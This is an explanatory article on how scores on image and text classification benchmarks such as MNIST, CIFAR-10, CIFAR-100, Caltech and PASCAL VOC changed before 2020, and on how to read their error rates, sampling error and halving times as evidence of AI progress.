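# How scores on image and text classification benchmarks changed before 2020, and what they say about the pace of AI progress

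## How benchmark scores are read and compared

A classification benchmark is a fixed dataset and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each system receives an image or a piece of text and must pick a label for it from a list. For example, it may have to identify which of ten handwritten digits an image shows, which of a thousand kinds of object a photograph contains, or whether a film review is favourable. During the 2010s, error rates on the best-known classification benchmarks fell steeply, while the lists of labels grew from ten or twenty entries to a thousand or more. These scores form some of the longest series of measurements in AI research, and forecasters use them to judge how fast the field is progressing.

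*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces the practice to Bell Labs in 1959, where Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky collected the 26 capital letters and ten digits in the handwriting of 50 people and scanned the resulting 1,800 characters onto punch cards. Highleyman mailed a copy to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs, who built his character reader using the characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten.

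### Labels, test sets and error rates

A system's class set is the list of labels it must choose from. Highleyman's had 36 classes. Researchers build a system on labelled training examples, then score it on a test set of labelled examples that they held back. Otherwise, a program could get a perfect score by memorising its training examples. The error rate is the share of test examples that the system gets wrong, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Many datasets also have a validation set, which developers use to try out design choices before the final scoring.

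Bledsoe's program got about 60% of the test characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation, using the same split, reduced the error rate to 41.7%. His result became the state of the art, the best published score on a benchmark at a given date. A team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) later reached 31.7%, and 12% when it limited the classes to the ten digits. The SRI researchers also informally tested people on the full set of characters, and these readers got 15.7% wrong. This is a human baseline, the score people get on the same benchmark under stated conditions. SRI's machine made about twice as many mistakes on the full set as people did. The human error rate also showed that the images, at 12 by 12 black-and-white dots, were poor data.

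When a benchmark has many classes, researchers often report two error rates. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the system's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which none of its first five guesses is correct. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports that the annual challenge on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into a thousand classes, ranked entrants mainly by top-5 error. *Ristretto* (2016), a thesis on simplifying image networks, says this more lenient measure is popular because some of the classes are so alike that people struggle to tell them apart. A system's top-5 error can never exceed its top-1 error, so comparing one paper's top-1 figure with another's top-5 figure can make the difference between the two measures look like progress.

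The number of classes also sets the chance level, the score that random guessing would get. With *k* equally common classes, one random guess has a 1/*k* chance of being right, and five different guesses have a 5/*k* chance of including the right label.

| Number of classes | Chance accuracy, top-1 | Chance accuracy, top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | not applicable |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 25% |
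| 100 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

An accuracy of 60% is therefore weak on a two-class test, where guessing scores 50%, but 600 times the chance level on a thousand-class test. Bledsoe's 40% was far above the 2.8% expected from guessing among 36 characters. Dividing one by the number of classes doesn't give the right floor when some classes are more common than others. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that the floor then depends on the dataset. If nine in ten film reviews are favourable, a program that always answers "favourable" scores 90%.

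Scores also have a ceiling, usually below 100%, because test sets contain label errors, which are examples whose recorded answer is wrong or is only one of several right answers. These errors are hard to avoid because dataset builders often label examples automatically or through crowds of online workers, techniques that *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* describes as inherently error-prone. If 2% of the recorded answers are wrong, a system that is always right will score 98%, and a system can score higher only by reproducing some of the mistakes.

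Chance and ceiling mark the ends of the scale, but the difficulty in between depends on the material as well as the number of classes. Ten kinds of blurred photograph can be much harder to sort than ten digits. According to the essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the ranking of systems tends to carry over from one dataset to another, but their accuracies do not, even when the datasets are similar. A 5% error rate therefore does not represent the same level of performance on every benchmark.

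### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a different sample from the same source would give a slightly different score. If a system has a probability *e* of getting any one example wrong, and its mistakes on different examples are independent, the number of mistakes on *n* examples follows a binomial distribution, the same one that governs coin tosses. The standard error, or typical size of the random deviation, is then

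SE = √( *e* (1 − *e*) / *n* ).

If a system misclassifies 100 of 10,000 test images, its error rate is 1% and the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, or ten images. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so in this example it runs from 0.8% to 1.2%. Scores on small test sets are much less precise. With 200 examples and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is 2.1 points.

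Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tested the formula by experiment. They repeatedly trained classifiers on resampled versions of one image dataset and two text datasets, and the spread of the scores matched the binomial prediction reasonably well. They also found that this noise was similar in size to the improvements between successive published records. This casts doubt on many individual records but little on a long series, because a fall in error rate from 20% to 2% over several years is dozens of standard errors on a test set of 10,000 examples.

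The formula understates the noise when examples come in groups. It gives a standard error of 2.6 points for Chow's 41.7% on 360 test characters, but only ten people wrote those characters, so one person's poor handwriting affects 36 of them. On a modern reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times what the formula gives.

Comparing two systems on the same test set makes it easier to tell whether a gap between their scores is due to luck, because both are tested on the same hard examples. Suppose that system A misses 100 of 10,000 images and system B misses 120. An analyst who treats the scores as separate samples gets a standard error of 0.15 points for the gap of 0.2 points, which could easily be luck. If both systems miss 80 of the same images, however, then only A misses 20 images and only B misses 40. The standard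 error of the gap drops to 0.08 points, and the gap is unlikely to be luck. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever the answers to individual questions are available. An analyst who has only the two published totals has to use the larger standard error.

A record score also partly reflects luck, since it is the best of many attempts. If twenty systems all had a true error rate of 1% and made their mistakes independently, the lowest measured error on 10,000 images would be about 0.8%. Hardt and Recht show that for *k* systems fixed in advance and *n* test examples, the largest gap between measured and true error grows slowly with *k*, in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*). This guarantee no longer holds once developers use earlier test scores to design their next system, as they routinely do.

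These concerns still apply. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, cite a public competition on images of tissue samples in which the leading systems were statistically indistinguishable. They also find that more than half of the most-used datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 examples. They propose dividing the data into training and test portions many times and averaging the results. On real data, 20 such divisions could be equivalent to using a test set up to about eleven times as large. However, the system must be retrained for each division. Nearly all old scores come from one fixed division, so applying the method to them would require rebuilding the old systems.

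### Three ways to express a change

If accuracy on a benchmark rises from 90% to 95%, and later from 98% to 99%, the first gain is five times the second in percentage points. But each gain halves the error rate, from 10% to 5% in the first case and from 2% to 1% in the second.

Percentage points show how many more examples out of a hundred a system now gets right, which is useful in practice. They are a poor measure of pace, because once the error rate on a benchmark has fallen to 3%, even a perfect method can gain only three points. Ratios between error rates avoid that problem, so researchers often plot error rates on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios cover equal distances. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) plots ImageNet error rates this way against the computing power used to achieve them.

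Adding time to the ratio gives the halving time, the time in which the best error rate on a benchmark falls by half. If the error shrinks by the same proportion every year, then after *T* years

*e*(new) = *e*(old) × (1/2)^(*T*/*H*),

and solving for the halving time *H* gives

*H* = *T* × ln 2 / ln( *e*(old) / *e*(new) ).

For example, a fall in error rate from 12% to 5% in four years means a halving time of 4 × 0.693 / 0.875, or about 3.2 years. Halving times can be compared between benchmarks that have different starting error rates and cover different lengths of time.

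The ratio between two error rates becomes unreliable when both are close to zero. A fall from 0.2% to 0.1% on 10,000 images halves the error rate, but the difference is only ten images, and the standard error of the difference between two separately reported scores is more than five images. Label errors in the test set also distort the ratio. If they prevent a system from getting below 0.5%, a fall from 2% to 1% removes two thirds of the avoidable mistakes, and progress measured by halving time looks slower than it was.

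### Three generations of methods

The SRI team's character reader belongs to the oldest generation, in which engineers choose what to measure and a simple classifier assigns a label from those measurements, called hand-designed features. The team computed 84 features, each recording whether an edge of a certain orientation appeared in a certain region of the image, and passed them to a classifier built from linear functions, which add up the features with learned weights. The usual equivalent for text was the bag of words, which represents a text by its word counts and ignores word order. It works surprisingly often, although it gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same representation.

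Hand-designed features let a model learn from less data if the engineers choose them well. Thompson and colleagues simulated the trade-off with a problem in which ten out of a thousand possible variables mattered. A model given only the right ten needed 15 observations to reach a certain level of performance. A model given all thousand needed 1,500 to reach the same level, or 175 with a penalty on using too many variables. But when the expert picked one of the ten variables wrongly, extra data soon stopped helping the smaller model, and the model with all thousand overtook it.

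Neural networks trained on the task's own data are flexible models of this sort. A network passes its input through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on the training examples. A convolutional network, the type that came to dominate image classification, learns small filters and applies them across the whole image or text, so a filter for a curved edge works wherever the edge appears. Training thus produces the edge detectors that the SRI engineers had to devise. For decades, the obstacle was too little computing power. Thompson and colleagues identify the move to graphics processors as the turning point. It made training 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012, the year a convolutional network called AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge.

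Developers of the latest generation of systems first train a network on a large general dataset (pretraining) and then adjust it on the data of one task (fine-tuning). Bouthillier and colleagues used pretrained networks in two of their test cases. To mark out objects in photographs, they started from a network trained on ImageNet, and to judge the sentiment of sentences, they started from BERT, a language network trained on a large body of text. Pretraining on text needs no human labels because the network can learn by predicting words in the text. When all systems learn only from a benchmark's own examples, a better score points to a better method, but a pretrained system may score higher because of what it learned from other data.

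### Where the old scores come from

Most scores from before 2020 come from the papers that introduced each system and from the reports of organised challenges. For years, Papers With Code was the convenient way to find them. Launched in 2018, the website let researchers and volunteers enter published results, sorted by task and dataset. It joined Facebook's AI division in 2019. Meta (formerly Facebook) shut the site down in July 2025 and redirected its address to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) by CodeSOTA, a rival tracker.

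Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* offers historical evaluation tables for download, along with some 300,000 links between papers and code. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, describe historical benchmark tables as lost and not fully recoverable, which is too pessimistic about the scores themselves. Hugging Face dates the archive's files to the end of July, and nobody corrects or extends them. A successor has been running at a slightly different address since May 2026. That month, Niels (2026) reported in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that it had about 3,000 results, which were being added gradually, starting with the models in Hugging Face's own software library. The archive remains the better source for results from the 2010s.

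Papers With Code was incomplete even at its height. Ott and colleagues sampled 365 papers that cited any of 20 benchmark datasets and found 14 that had set a new record. Extrapolating from this sample, they estimated that the site held about a third of all record-setting papers. An estimate based on 14 papers is rough, and by the binomial formula the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds. They also found 87 measures for which the site treated higher scores as better on some benchmarks and lower scores as better on others, an easy mistake to make when accuracy is confused with error rate.

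A series compiled from such sources may also mix scores from different data splits. From 2012 the ImageNet challenge had 50,000 validation images, whose labels developers could see, and 100,000 test images, whose labels the organisers kept to themselves. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* used the validation images as the test set for most of its experiments, and sent only certain systems to the official server for scoring on the hidden labels. *Ristretto* notes that published ImageNet figures may refer to either set. Mixing the two can mislead because developers could tune their systems to the validation images but not to the test images.

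Undeclared extra training data can also make comparisons misleading. When a table lists a network trained only on the benchmark's own examples next to one pretrained on a far larger collection, the difference in their scores may come from the data rather than the method. Outsiders may not know what the training data contained for recent systems trained on web text. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* proposes fine-tuning every system on the same task data before comparing them. This requires access to the systems, so someone compiling old results can only list systems with and without extra data in separate series, to the extent that the papers disclose the difference.

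Collecting published scores can be automated, but comparing them still takes judgement. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks of linked data points. He found that copying numbers out of tables no longer causes errors, but that incompatible results can still end up in one ranking, and that deciding whether two results are comparable is hard even for people. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one older method had a significantly worse score than an earlier paper had reported for it. This figure is probably somewhat high, since Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons and counted any difference as significant when neither paper gave a margin of error. Still, a new method's lead over older ones in its own paper is weak evidence of progress, and a historical series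 should use each older method's best score from any comparable source.

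## MNIST and CIFAR, with ten and a hundred classes

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. *THE MNIST DATABASE* describes how LeCun, Cortes and Burges assembled it from two collections of the US standards agency NIST. NIST meant the collection written by Census Bureau employees for training and the one written by high-school students for testing. The employees' digits were much cleaner, so a system trained on them could have failed on the students' digits even if its method was sound. LeCun and colleagues therefore put equal numbers of digits from each collection into both the training set and the test set. As in Bledsoe's experiment, no writer appears in both sets.

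In 1998 LeCun and his co-workers published results for a wide range of methods. A linear classifier working directly on the pixels got 12% of the test digits wrong. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each digit the label of the training images most similar to it, got 5% wrong, and a convolutional network called LeNet-5 got 0.95% wrong. Adding distorted copies of the digits to the training set cut LeNet-5's error to 0.8%. This technique, called data augmentation, provides more examples without more labelling, because a slightly shifted or slanted digit is still the same digit. The best result of 1998, 0.7%, came from a combination of several smaller networks that were also trained on distorted copies.

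| Year | Best MNIST error | Test images wrong | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.7% | 70 | Combined LeNet-4 convolutional networks, distorted copies |
| 2002 | 0.56% | 56 | Support vector machine, shifted copies |
| 2003 | 0.4% | 40 | Convolutional network, elastic distortions |
| 2010 | 0.35% | 35 | Six-layer network trained on a graphics processor |
| 2011 | 0.27% | 27 | Committee of 7 convolutional networks |
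| 2012 | 0.23% | 23 | Committee of 35 convolutional networks |
| 2013 | 0.21% | 21 | Committee of 5 networks trained with DropConnect |

Among the methods tested in 1998, the highest error rate was seventeen times the lowest. Over the next 15 years, new records reduced the lowest rate by a further factor of 3.3, and much of that came from better ways of distorting the training images. In 2003, the same kind of convolutional network had an error rate of 0.6% with simple shifts, rotations and stretches, and 0.4% with elastic distortions, which bend the pen strokes. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, compared four leading systems and found that all of them took special measures to handle variation in the images. The type of classifier, such as a neural network, a support vector machine or a nearest-neighbour classifier,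 seemed to matter less.

The later records relied on committees, which average the outputs of several networks. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, trained five networks on each of seven versions of the digits, the original and six rescaled to different widths. The 35 networks had error rates between 0.29% and 0.59%, with a mean of 0.44%, but averaging their outputs reduced the error rate to 0.23%. A single network trained on all seven versions had an error rate of 0.52%, so the gain came from the averaging and not from the additional images.

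### When a record is two images

In *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013) trained networks while setting randomly chosen weights to zero. A committee of five networks reached an error rate of 0.21% on MNIST, which is 21 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, compared with 23 at an error rate of 0.23%. The standard error at 0.23% is 0.048 percentage points, or almost five images. For the difference between two separately reported scores, the standard error is between six and seven images.

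A lead of two images is too small to show that the new system is better, even in a paired comparison. In the most favourable case, the new system classifies correctly every digit the old one did, plus two more. If the systems were equally good, each of those two disagreements could have gone either way, and both would favour the new system a quarter of the time. In Wan and colleagues' control experiment, a committee of five ordinary networks with the same design and augmentation, but without DropConnect, also scored 0.21%.

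Keysers had the list of mistakes for each of his four systems, so he could draw new test sets at random from the old one and count how often one system beat another. A system with an error rate of 0.42% had a 92% probability of being truly better than one at 0.54%, just short of the usual 95% threshold. The three weaker systems, at 0.54%, 0.56% and 0.63%, were statistically indistinguishable. The fall from 70 mistakes in 1998 to 23 in 2012 is about five standard errors, so the long trend on MNIST is real, although many of the individual steps may be due to chance.

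By 2012 MNIST scores were also close to the ceiling. The usual human baseline is an error rate of about 0.2%, but Keysers notes that this is an estimate, never measured on the whole test set. A badly written 4 can look like a 9, and Keysers argues that one might prefer a classifier that gives the more sensible answer over one that matches the recorded label. Cireşan and colleagues found wrong labels and broken strokes among their committee's 23 mistakes, and in 20 of those cases its second guess matched the label. Later committees made 17 mistakes and then nine. At that level, a lower error rate may reflect closer agreement with the labellers' choices rather than a better ability to read digits.

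MNIST has no official validation set, and Keysers warns that some groups may have tried many settings on the test images and reported the best result. Because of this concern, researchers later rebuilt a larger test set to check the old scores.

### CIFAR-10 from 2010 to 2019

Like MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consist of small images, but these are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took them from a collection of 80 million tiny images found through web searches. They paid students to reject images that did not fit their search term, and named the datasets after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the work. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training and 10,000 test images for each dataset. CIFAR-10 has ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

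Photographs are much harder to sort than digits, because a bird can appear at any size, in any pose and against any background. The best systems of 2010 and 2011 were an intermediate step between hand-designed features and neural networks. They used clustering to find typical small patches in the images, measured how closely each part of a new image resembled those patches, and passed the results to a simple classifier. Their error rate was 20.4% in late 2010 and 18.0% a year later.

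Then Cireşan and colleagues cut the record error to 11.21% in February 2012, using deep convolutional networks trained on graphics processors. Adding slightly shifted copies of the training images reduced the error of a single network from 28% to 20%. Scaling, rotating and further shifting the copies removed another three points, and averaging eight networks lowered the error from 17.42% to 11.21%. Without these altered copies, their single network would have been well behind the clustering methods.

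Other researchers looked for ways to do without the additional copies. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) proposed a remedy called dropout. For each training example, the program switches off each hidden unit with a probability of one half, so no unit can rely on particular others being present. For testing, it switches all units back on and halves their outgoing weights, which approximates averaging a huge number of different networks but takes only as much computation as running one. On CIFAR-10, using dropout in the last hidden layer lowered the error from 16.6% to 15.6%.

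*Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) introduced a type of unit designed to go with dropout. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and passes on the largest. Without augmentation, a maxout network lowered the record error rate on CIFAR-10 from 14.98% to 11.68%. Part of that gain came from larger networks and a new way of preparing the images. These changes alone were enough to take conventional units past the old record. With augmentation, maxout lowered the record only from 9.5% to 9.38%, a difference of 12 of the 10,000 test images. Dropout and maxout thus mattered most when the training data were limited to the original images. *Network In Network* (2013), whose filters are themselves small neural networks, lowered the records to 10.41% without augmentation and 8.81% with it.

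The scores from 2014 onwards in the table below come from OpenCodePapers, a community list of published results. Its dates appear to be when each paper first went online, so a score added in a later version would be dated too early. Such lists also miss some record scores, as Ott and colleagues found for Papers With Code.

| Date | Best CIFAR-10 error | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2010 | 20.4% | Image patches found by clustering, simple classifier |
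| December 2011 | 18.0% | Patches combined into larger features |
| February 2012 | 11.21% | Committee of eight convolutional networks, augmentation |
| 2012 | 9.5% | Automatic search for training settings, augmentation |
| February 2013 | 9.38% | Maxout and dropout, augmentation |
| Mid-2013 | 9.32% | Committee of 12 DropConnect networks, augmentation |
| December 2013 | 8.81% | Network in Network and dropout, augmentation |
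| September 2014 | 6.3% | Spatially sparse convolutional network |
| December 2014 | 3.5% | Fractional max-pooling |
| August 2016 | 3.46% | Densely connected network (DenseNet) |
| October 2016 | 3.31% | Pyramidal residual network |
| January 2017 | 2.98% | Network with rotating filters |
| September 2017 | 2.12% | Squeeze-and-excitation network, random masking of images |
| November 2018 | 1.0% | Very large network (GPipe), pretraining on outside images |
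| January 2019 | 0.97% | Network layout found by automated search (LaNet) |
| December 2019 | 0.63% | Residual network (BiT-L), pretraining on outside images |

The biggest proportional fall within a single year came in 2014, from 8.81% to 3.5%. Convolutional networks normally halve the width of the image several times, and a 32-pixel image is down to one pixel after five halvings. Fractional max-pooling shrinks the image by less each time, which leaves room for many more layers.

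Residual networks are the best-known innovation of the following years, and their designers won the ImageNet challenge with them in 2015. Each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to its own input, which makes it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers. But on CIFAR-10, the version with 1,001 layers had an error rate of 4.6% in March 2016, which did not beat the record from December 2014. A pyramidal residual network did set a record in October 2016, and the network that held the record at the end of 2019 was also residual.

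The last large fall coincided with pretraining. The best score in 2017 was 2.12%, and the two pretrained networks in the table reached 1.0% and 0.63%. These two networks also learned from outside images, so their scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Better augmentation also continued to help. In May 2019 Fast AutoAugment, which searches for useful ways to distort the training images, reached 1.7%. OpenCodePapers lists LaNet's 0.97% with no mention of outside images, so pretraining may not have been necessary to reach 1%.

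All of these scores come from the same 10,000 test images. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) found that accuracies were 4% to 10% lower on a newly collected test set.

### How people do on CIFAR-10

In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that he classified about 94% of 400 images correctly, and that he considered some of the ones he missed unfair. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 92% to 96%, and it accounts for the choice of images but not for differences between people.

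Machines were then about 80% accurate. Karpathy thought it would be hard to go higher, but suspected that 85% to 90% might be possible. Cireşan and colleagues came near the top of that range in February 2012, and another system passed 90% later that year. By December 2014, the best system's error rate was 3.5%, just below the lower end of the confidence interval for Karpathy's own error rate. In a 2015 update, he wrote that his prediction had been "way off". His forecast is a useful warning because he underestimated what other methods would do within two years, even though he had studied the images closely and understood the best method of the time.

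For a much larger study, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person sorted 200 CIFAR-10 test images, 20 from each class. The researchers showed an obvious image after every 20 trials to check that people were paying attention, and dropped the 14 who failed too many checks. That left 511,400 judgements, or about 51 for each of the 10,000 images.

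Peterson and colleagues wanted to know how people's answers for each image were distributed, rather than to measure a single human score. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree. Those disagreements contained information that networks could learn from. Training eight types of network on the full spread of human answers, instead of the single official label, raised their average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less similar images taken from ImageNet.

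Disagreement also makes "human performance" on this benchmark ambiguous. It can mean how often one person's answers match the labels, as in Karpathy's test, or how often the most common answer among 51 people does. The most common answer should be more accurate, for the same reason that a committee of networks usually beats its members. A fair comparison would set one person against a single network, and a group of people against a committee. Karpathy's 94% is one person's score, so it is a baseline for single networks.

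### Ten times the classes, a tenth of the examples

CIFAR-100 has the same image format as CIFAR-10 and the same number of training and test images. But it has 100 classes instead of ten, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. Developers often tested the same design on both datasets, which makes the pair one of the closest available comparisons between classifying with few labels and with many.

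By the end of 2013, researchers had published scores on both for several methods, including the three compared below. During training, stochastic pooling picks values at random when it shrinks the image. Goodfellow and colleagues developed maxout. *From Maxout to Channel-Out* (2013) presents the channel-out network, a variant of maxout in which both the position and the size of the strongest signal carry information.

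| Method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic pooling | 15.13% | 42.51% | 2.8 |
| Maxout | 11.68% | 38.57% | 3.3 |
| Channel-out | 13.20% | 36.59% | 2.8 |

Moving from 10 to 100 classes roughly tripled maxout's error, and the lower chance level explains little of the increase. Random guessing gets 90% of images wrong on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100. Maxout made 13% as many mistakes as guessing on CIFAR-10 and 39% as many on CIFAR-100, which is still a ratio of 3.0.

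Progress on CIFAR-100 was at least four years behind progress on CIFAR-10. The first experiments on CIFAR-10, in 2009, had an error rate of about 35%. In December 2013, the channel-out network still had an error rate of 36.59% on CIFAR-100.

Progress from one method to the next also looked different on the two datasets. Maxout's error was 23% lower than stochastic pooling's on CIFAR-10 but only 9% lower on CIFAR-100, although the drop in percentage points was slightly larger on CIFAR-100 (3.9 points, against 3.5 on CIFAR-10). The channel-out network did worse than maxout on CIFAR-10 but better on CIFAR-100. Both gaps between channel-out and maxout are about three standard errors, so tuning is a more likely explanation than sampling error. Goodfellow and colleagues were short of time and applied the settings that had worked on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 without much further testing, so their 38.57%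 error probably understates what maxout could do.

None of this isolates the effect of the number of classes, because the number of examples per class changes with it. Peterson and colleagues trained their networks on only 9,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time, or about 900 per class, and the average error with ordinary labels was 16.5%. When other researchers trained versions of several of the same designs on all 50,000 images, the error rates were 3% to 5%. The versions and training schedules differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a shortage of examples alone can multiply the error by three or more, which is as large as the whole gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

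Keysers cites a much weaker effect for printed and handwritten characters, where ten times as much training data cuts the error roughly in half. If the same rule held for photographs, a tenth of the data would raise maxout's error from 11.68% to about 23%, and the remaining rise to 38.57% would have to come from the classes themselves. The two estimates are far apart, and the benchmark scores don't show which is closer for maxout. Finding out would require training the same network on CIFAR-10 with 500 images per class.

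CIFAR-100 has more classes than CIFAR-10, and they are also more alike. CIFAR-10's classes don't overlap, and neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five related classes. One group consists of maples, oaks, palms, pines and willows, and another of babies, boys, girls, men and women. Telling an oak from a maple at 32 by 32 pixels would be hard even if they were the only two classes. A hundred classes as distinct as ships and frogs might have produced a much smaller gap in scores.

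### Halving times and plateaus

The halving times below use the best published scores for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, they start from the 43.71% scored by a method that learned how to combine neighbouring features, and end with the channel-out network's score. Both scores date from 2013, so the true interval between them was at most a year.

| Benchmark | Period | Change in error | Halving time |
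|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 to 2003 | 0.7% to 0.4% | 6 years |
| MNIST | 2003 to 2010 | 0.4% to 0.35% | 36 years |
| MNIST | 2010 to 2012 | 0.35% to 0.23% | 3 years |
| MNIST | whole period, 1998 to 2012 | 0.7% to 0.23% | 9 years |
| CIFAR-10 | late 2010 to December 2014 | 20.4% to 3.5% | 1.6 years |
| CIFAR-10 | December 2014 to January 2017 | 3.5% to 2.98% | 9 years |
| CIFAR-10 | January 2017 to December 2019 | 2.98% to 0.63% | 1.3 years |
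| CIFAR-10 | whole period, late 2010 to 2019 | 20.4% to 0.63% | 1.8 years |
| CIFAR-100 | within 2013 | 43.71% to 36.59% | under 4 years |

CIFAR-10's error halved more than four times as fast as MNIST's, but MNIST had less room to improve. Its error was already below 1% in 1998, and few mistakes remained except on hard or mislabelled digits. CIFAR-10 didn't reach that level until 2019. The MNIST figures for short periods are also unreliable. The apparent acceleration after 2010 amounts to 12 images, or about one and a half standard errors.

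The figure for CIFAR-100 covers too short a time to establish a trend, but it gives another way to estimate the lag. Maxout had an error rate of 38.57% on CIFAR-100 and 11.68% on CIFAR-10. Falling from the first rate to the second takes 1.7 halvings, which would take just under three years at CIFAR-10's early pace and up to about seven years at CIFAR-100's 2013 pace.

Progress on CIFAR-10 stalled twice. From December 2014 to August 2016, the record improved by only four images. By December 2019, the error rate had fallen by 82%, so a forecaster who had concluded from the first plateau that the benchmark was nearly exhausted would have been wrong. The second plateau has lasted longer. A network pretrained on outside images reached 0.5% error in October 2020, beating the 2019 record by 13 images, only slightly more than one standard error. According to OpenCodePapers, another network equalled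 that score in 2023, and none had beaten it by May 2026. MNIST scores had plateaued by about 2012.

Whether a curve seems to flatten also depends on the scale. The blogger srconstantin first described image recognition as slowing down because the yearly gains in accuracy were shrinking. srconstantin then replotted the records of six image benchmarks using the logarithm of the error rate. On that scale, the records showed continued improvement, except possibly on MNIST.

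## The move from twenty classes to ten thousand

CIFAR's images are tiny, and each shows a single kind of object. Researchers who wanted to recognise objects in ordinary photographs used other datasets, which in the 2000s typically had between four and 256 classes. By 2010 one team had tested classifiers on more than 10,000 classes.

### Caltech-101 and Caltech-256

In 2004, the California Institute of Technology released Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of 101 kinds of object. Its makers downloaded images from Google and removed those that did not fit the class, according to *Caltech 256* (Griffin, Holub and Perona, 2022), the archive record of a successor dataset. Developers commonly trained their systems on only 15 to 30 images per class, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The pictures were otherwise easy, as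 *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* notes, because most had little or no clutter and showed the object in the centre, in a stereotyped pose.

Griffin, Holub and Perona built Caltech-256 in 2007 to be harder than Caltech-101. Four sorters went through 92,652 web images and kept the 32.1% they rated as clear examples. Each class now had at least 80 images, up from 31, and the objects varied more in size and background. Griffin and colleagues wrote in their notes that "Performance is halved". CVSSP, a computer vision centre at the University of Surrey, lists their method at 67.6% accuracy on Caltech-101 and 34.1% on Caltech-256 on its *Related papers* pages for the two datasets. The accuracy expected from random guessing fell from 1% to 0.4%, too little to explain the drop. The class set and the difficulty of the photographs changed together, so we can't tell from these two scores how much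 each contributed.

### PASCAL VOC and average precision

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) contest ran every year from 2005 to 2012 with European Union funding. It used a short list of classes and difficult photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The organisers' slides, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, show the number of classes growing from 4 to 10 and then to 20. The final list covered vehicles, household objects, six animals and people.

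A VOC photograph can show a person, a sofa and a dog, so the organisers asked 20 yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it contains a dog, instead of asking for one label. For each question, a system gave every test image a confidence value, and the scoring program ranked the images from highest to lowest confidence.

Average precision (AP), the score for each class, measures how well this ranking puts images with dogs ahead of those without. At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of images so far that contain a dog, and recall is the share of all dog images found so far. AP averages precision over the whole range of recall. Suppose three of ten images contain a dog and a system ranks them first, second and fifth. The precision at those three places is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the AP is their average, 87%.

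Until 2009 the organisers sampled precision at only 11 levels of recall. They switched to using every point in 2010 because 11 levels were too few to separate weak systems from one another, so AP figures published before and after the change measure slightly different quantities.

A random ranking gets an AP roughly equal to the share of images that contain the class. In the 2012 training and validation images, that share was 35% for people, 2.6% for cows and 7% on average across the 20 classes. The organisers' retrospective, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues), corrected the 2012 results for these differences. The correction moved "person" from second to 13th in the ranking of classes by score.

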